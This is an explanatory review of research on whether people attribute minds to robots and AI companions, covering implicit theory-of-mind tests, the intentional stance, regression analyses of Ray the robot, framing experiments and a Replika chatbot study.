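In the 2020 study, Banks also asked participants directly whether the character they had seen had a mind. She found no association between their answers and the implicit signals in the five tests. People who explained a robot's white lie by its wish to spare someone's feelings were not detectably more likely to say it had a mind than people who attributed the lie to programming.

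Banks suggested that two kinds of response compete. Watching a robot triggers a social reaction, which the tests detect. A direct question makes people deliberate, or fall back on a rule of thumb such as "machines don't have minds", and their answer may override the social reaction.

Koban and Banks describe reasons why people might deny that a robot has a mind even if they see mental abilities in it. In earlier research, people distinguished humans from machines by origin, naturalness or having a soul, and a robot can't meet these criteria by behaving cleverly. People may also be embarrassed to say they saw a mind, because that would mean admitting they had treated a machine as company, which many consider odd. If so, denials should become less common as talking to machines becomes normal.

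The lack of an association is weaker evidence than it seems, because mentalistic answers were rare in two of the five tests, leaving little variation to relate to anything else. Banks could have missed a modest association, though probably not a strong one.

### Using mental terms without believing in them

People who attribute beliefs to a robot but deny that it has a mind may not be contradicting themselves. They can use Dennett's intentional stance to predict what a system will do whether or not it really has beliefs and desires. Someone could then say "it thinks the ball is in the basket", correctly predict the robot's next move, and still deny that it has a mind.

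Thellman and Ziemke defend this reading. They distinguish whether people think robots have minds from which mental states people ascribe to them. In their example, Donald Duck angrily chases two chipmunks because they are stealing his popcorn. Viewers explain the chase by his anger, even though they know a drawing isn't angry. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that whether people believe such states are real affects how well they predict behaviour. They also cite research in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then denied that it had a mind.

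People can learn what a robot is able to know without being asked whether it has a mind. For an eye-tracking experiment in *Do You See what I See?* (2020), Thellman and Ziemke showed people a video of a humanoid robot that had to point to the basket containing a ball. Somebody drew an opaque curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball. Of the 13 viewers who looked towards one of the robot's arms before it moved, 11 looked towards the arm on the side where the robot had last seen the ball. In a follow-up, the robot turned out to see through opaque curtains, or to be unable to see through transparent ones. Viewers predicted its first response correctly 26% of the time and its fifth 69% of the time.

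Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, use Dennett's design stance and intentional stance to explain why people treat social robots as designed artefacts yet interact with them as if they were agents. People might take the intentional stance when asked about a white lie, and the design stance when asked whether the robot has a mind.

In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, the philosopher of science Datteri (2025) objects that this makes attribution too easy. Datteri argues that for John to attribute a belief to a robot, John must believe that the robot has that belief. Saying so is neither necessary nor sufficient, because people attribute things silently and also say things they don't mean. But if John believes that the robot has the belief, he already thinks its mental state is real, since nobody can believe something "nonliterally". On this definition,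 it makes no sense to attribute a belief to a robot while taking no position on whether the belief exists.

If Datteri is right, people who give a mentalistic explanation and then deny the robot a mind may never have attributed anything to it. Datteri describes several things they could mean instead:

- An engineer says "it believes this is an apple" as shorthand for the output of the robot's object detector.
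- An adult playing with a child says the same thing about a character in their game.
- Somebody has no opinion about the robot's mind but assumes a belief for the sake of predicting what it will do, as a mathematician assumes a premise to see what follows. Datteri counts this as accepting a claim rather than believing it.

But Datteri also allows that people can sincerely deny that a robot has a mind while unknowingly believing that it does, which is close to Banks's explanation.

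Much of this dispute is about what "attribute" means, and Datteri presents the definition as a plausible starting point that others could question. The dispute still matters for Banks's tests, because her coders can't tell whether someone is using a mental term literally, as shorthand, or to play along. A follow-up question such as "Do you mean that literally?" would help, but it would also prompt the deliberation that Banks sees as a problem.

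Timing might separate the two explanations better. If deliberation suppresses a social reaction, people who must answer the mind question instantly should say yes more often than people with time to think, and their answers should match the implicit signals more closely. If people are only using mental terms as a tool, the time limit should make little difference. For a related problem, Koban and Banks recommend two-response procedures, in which people answer at once and then again after reflection.

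### Which abilities go with a "yes"

People's answers on the theory-of-mind tests didn't predict whether they said the robot had a mind, but their ratings of its abilities did. Koban and Banks reanalysed six studies with 967 participants, all of whom had watched or met the robot Ray. Participants rated Ray on Malle's 20-item scale, from 1 (strongly disagree that it has the ability) to 7 (strongly agree). Four items concern reality interaction, such as moving on its own. Eight concern affective capacity, such as feeling happy, and eight concern social-moral capacity, such as telling right from wrong. Participants also answered yes or no to whether Ray had a mind, based on what they had seen and heard.

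Koban and Banks used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a "yes" change as one rating rises and the other two stay the same. They ran it for each study and then pooled the results.

| What participants saw or did | People | Said "yes" | Odds ratio for affective capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind tests, on video | 125 | 70.4% as printed, probably 29.6% | 2.16 |
| Theory-of-mind tests, in person | 74 | 52.7% | 1.84 |
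| Socializing, tasks and play, in person | 106 | 47.2% | 2.03 |
| Moral and immoral behaviour, on video | 176 | 38.1% | 1.84 |
| Morally ambiguous behaviour, students | 76 | 55.3% | 1.41 (not significant) |
| Morally ambiguous behaviour, US panel | 410 | 56.1% | 1.70 |

The pooled odds ratio was 1.76 for affective capacity, 1.40 for reality interaction, and 1.08 for social-moral capacity. The social-moral result was not statistically significant. The reality-interaction result is less reliable than the affective one because it was significant in only one of the six studies, the largest.

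Suppose a man rates Ray's affective capacity at 2 and has a 33% chance of saying that Ray has a mind, which is odds of about 0.5. A woman rates affective capacity at 5 and gives the same ratings for everything else. Each extra point multiplies the odds by 1.76, so her odds are about 5.5 times his, or roughly 2.7, which is a 73% chance of saying yes. If the man had instead rated reality interaction three points higher, his chance would have risen only to about 58%.

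Koban and Banks think feeling matters most because people don't expect it of a robot. Most already assume that a robot can sense and move (average ratings for reality interaction ran from 4.6 to 5.5), so they learn little from seeing it do so, but a robot that seems to feel surprises them. A more mundane explanation is that many people include feelings in what they mean by "a mind", so the questions of whether a robot feels and whether it has a mind partly overlap.

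These results don't contradict the 2020 study, in which Banks found that the implicit signals weren't related to the explicit judgment. Koban and Banks compared two kinds of explicit judgment, since people rated Ray's abilities in answer to direct questions, and found that the two were related.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, suggest that whether implicit and explicit measures agree may depend on the kind of mental capacity. They write that most implicit indicators, such as false-belief answers, diverge from mind ascription, and that only "implicit affective-mind perceptions" correspond with it. They cite Koban and Banks for the second claim, but those perceptions were questionnaire ratings, on a scale that Koban and Banks themselves call a moderately direct measure. Their data therefore can't show that any implicit signal corresponds with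 mind ascription.

Banks and Li also suggest a simpler explanation, that people may see a mind in a machine while interacting with it but deny that it has one once they stop. This fits the 2020 result better, though participants in that study answered both kinds of question in one sitting.

The regressions don't show which judgment comes first. People may sense that a robot has feelings and conclude that it has a mind, or they may quickly decide that it has a mind and then rate its feelings higher to match. Koban and Banks accept both possibilities, because participants gave all their answers after seeing the robot. They also describe the analysis as exploratory, and it covers only one model of robot.

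### A discrepancy in the video study

The table's figure for the video study needs correcting. Koban and Banks list 88 of the 125 people, or 70.4%, as saying that Ray had a mind, but their regression implies that 37 did. With no ratings in the model, its intercept is the natural logarithm of the odds of a "yes". For this study the intercept is −0.87, which gives odds of 0.42 and a share of 29.6%. In the other five studies, the intercept matches the listed percentage.

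The classification rates also suggest that 37 people said yes. Koban and Banks report that the model correctly identified 88.6% of one group and 67.6% of the other, or 78 of 88 people and 25 of 37. In the other studies, the first rate they give fits the number of people who said no. If that holds here too, 88 people said no. Most likely, the "yes" and "no" counts were swapped in the table, which would not affect the odds ratios. The headings for the last two studies also seem to be swapped, since they imply that all 410 members of a nationally representative panel met the robot in person.

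By the corrected figure, 465 of the 967 participants (48%) said that Ray had a mind. Nass and Moon claimed in 2000 that people uniformly deny that computers have minds, so either robots are different or people have become more willing to say yes.

The correction also reverses the comparison between video and in-person encounters. As printed, mind ascription falls from 70.4% on video to 52.7% in person. With the video figure corrected to 29.6%, it is higher in person, as were the ratings of Ray's emotional capacity. The two groups also differed in age and recruitment, so neither version isolates the effect of live presence.

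### How wording and setting move the answer

If about half of people say yes, that still doesn't show how firmly they mean it. Thellman and Ziemke describe an experiment in which participants could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it "identified" the location. Participants preferred "identified", which doesn't attribute a mental state to the robot. A yes-or-no question about whether a robot has a mind doesn't offer an alternative like this.

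In the first of her three 2024 experiments on the "moral mind heuristic", Banks changed people's judgments of a robot with a single sentence. She uses the term for judging a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness together as one quick impression. The 422 participants read a claim that affirmed or denied one quality, such as that the robot had "NO AUTHENTIC INTELLIGENCE". They all then watched the same video of Ray introducing itself, and rated from 1 to 7 whether Ray had a mind, was capable of morality, could experience pain and was trustworthy.

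People gave higher ratings after a sentence affirming a quality than after one denying it, and which quality the sentence mentioned made no significant difference. For morality, the two ratings were 0.9 points apart. Nearly all the averages were below the middle of the scale. This is slightly at odds with the 48% who said yes to the direct question, though people who think "perhaps" may choose yes when there are only two options.

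The 400 participants in the second experiment first saw a mock magazine cover, either about good and decent robots or about fashion. They then watched either Ray or, for comparison, a woman who copied Ray's script and manner. Banks averaged the four ratings into one score. After the fashion cover, the woman scored 5.68 and Ray scored 2.83. After the robot cover, the woman scored 5.33 and Ray scored 2.99, so the robot cover lowered the woman's score by more than it raised Ray's.

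The gap of nearly three points between human and robot is more striking than the small effect of the cover. People answered the theory-of-mind tests in broadly the same way for robots and humans, but differed greatly in how they explicitly judged the two on mind, morality, pain and trust. The score combines these four judgments, so it isn't a pure measure of mind ascription, but it suggests that explicit judgments depend much more on whether the character is a robot than answers on the theory-of-mind tests do.

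The third experiment repeated the second in person, with 42 students in a laboratory. The combined measure became unstable, and none of the four ratings of the robot correlated significantly with another. The magazine cover had no effect, with average scores of 3.50 and 3.49. Some participants rated the robot high for mind or morality but very low for pain, which conflicts with the idea that feeling and having a mind go together.

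Banks suggests that the live robot distracted people or made them think harder. Several found its hissing air-powered muscles and darting eyes unsettling. Two-thirds of the students were also studying information science, so they may have had firmer views about machines. The small sample is another likely reason. If about half of the 42 students saw the robot, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.43 to be significant. Correlations in the first experiment ranged from 0.17 to 0.51, and most of them would not have been significant in a group that small.

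The failure of the magazine cover has a parallel in *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), which found that how researchers framed a robot and how it behaved influenced mind perception in virtual settings but not in the real world. A description may matter less once people have the robot in front of them.

### A description of an AI companion

Banks and Li studied a chatbot instead of a robot, and had people read a description of it before talking to it. They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Half read that a companion named Jackie computes its answers and has no mind or emotion. The other half read that Jackie thinks, has a warm personality and offers connection based on "deep mind and emotion". Everyone then chatted for 15 minutes with the same character on Replika, a companion app.

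The main outcome was how suitable Jackie seemed as a companion. People who read the minded description gave higher ratings for connective coordination, the sense of being in step with a partner who is present and caring (p = .04). Ratings for eudaimonic exchange, the sense that the relationship could inspire or improve them, hardly differed. Most averages were well below the middle of the scale in both groups. Banks and Li put the gap in connective coordination at 0.42 points out of 7, but their test statistics imply about 0.84. They seem to have used the average for the whole sample instead of the mindless group.

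The description had less effect on whether people saw a mind. On average, people who read the minded description rated Jackie's capacity for experience 0.11 points higher than they had earlier rated that of AI in general, while those who read the mindless one rated it 0.22 points lower. The difference between the groups was not significant. At the end, 12 of the 23 people who had read the minded description agreed that Jackie was a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of the other 23. That difference was not significant either, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a real effect.

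It is therefore uncertain whether Jackie seemed better company because people saw more of a mind in it. In the minded description, Jackie also had a warm personality, which could have raised the ratings by itself. As further evidence for a link, Banks and Li found that people who already believed that AI could feel tended to rate connective coordination higher, and people who believed that it could think and plan tended to rate eudaimonic exchange higher. But Banks and Li didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who like AI may have given higher ratings on everything.

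### Trust and moral standing

In a review of earlier research, Banks reports that people who say a robot has a mind tend to trust it more, and that the same link appears with indirect measures, such as inferred intentions. People who say a robot has a mind are also more likely to think that it has a right to protection, that it can choose to do good, and that it could be dangerous.

Some of these links may run the other way. When people see someone harm a robot, they tend to attribute more of a mind to it, apparently because harm seems to imply a victim. Helping a robot can have the same effect. A person who says that a robot deserves protection because it has a mind may have felt protective before attributing a mind to it.
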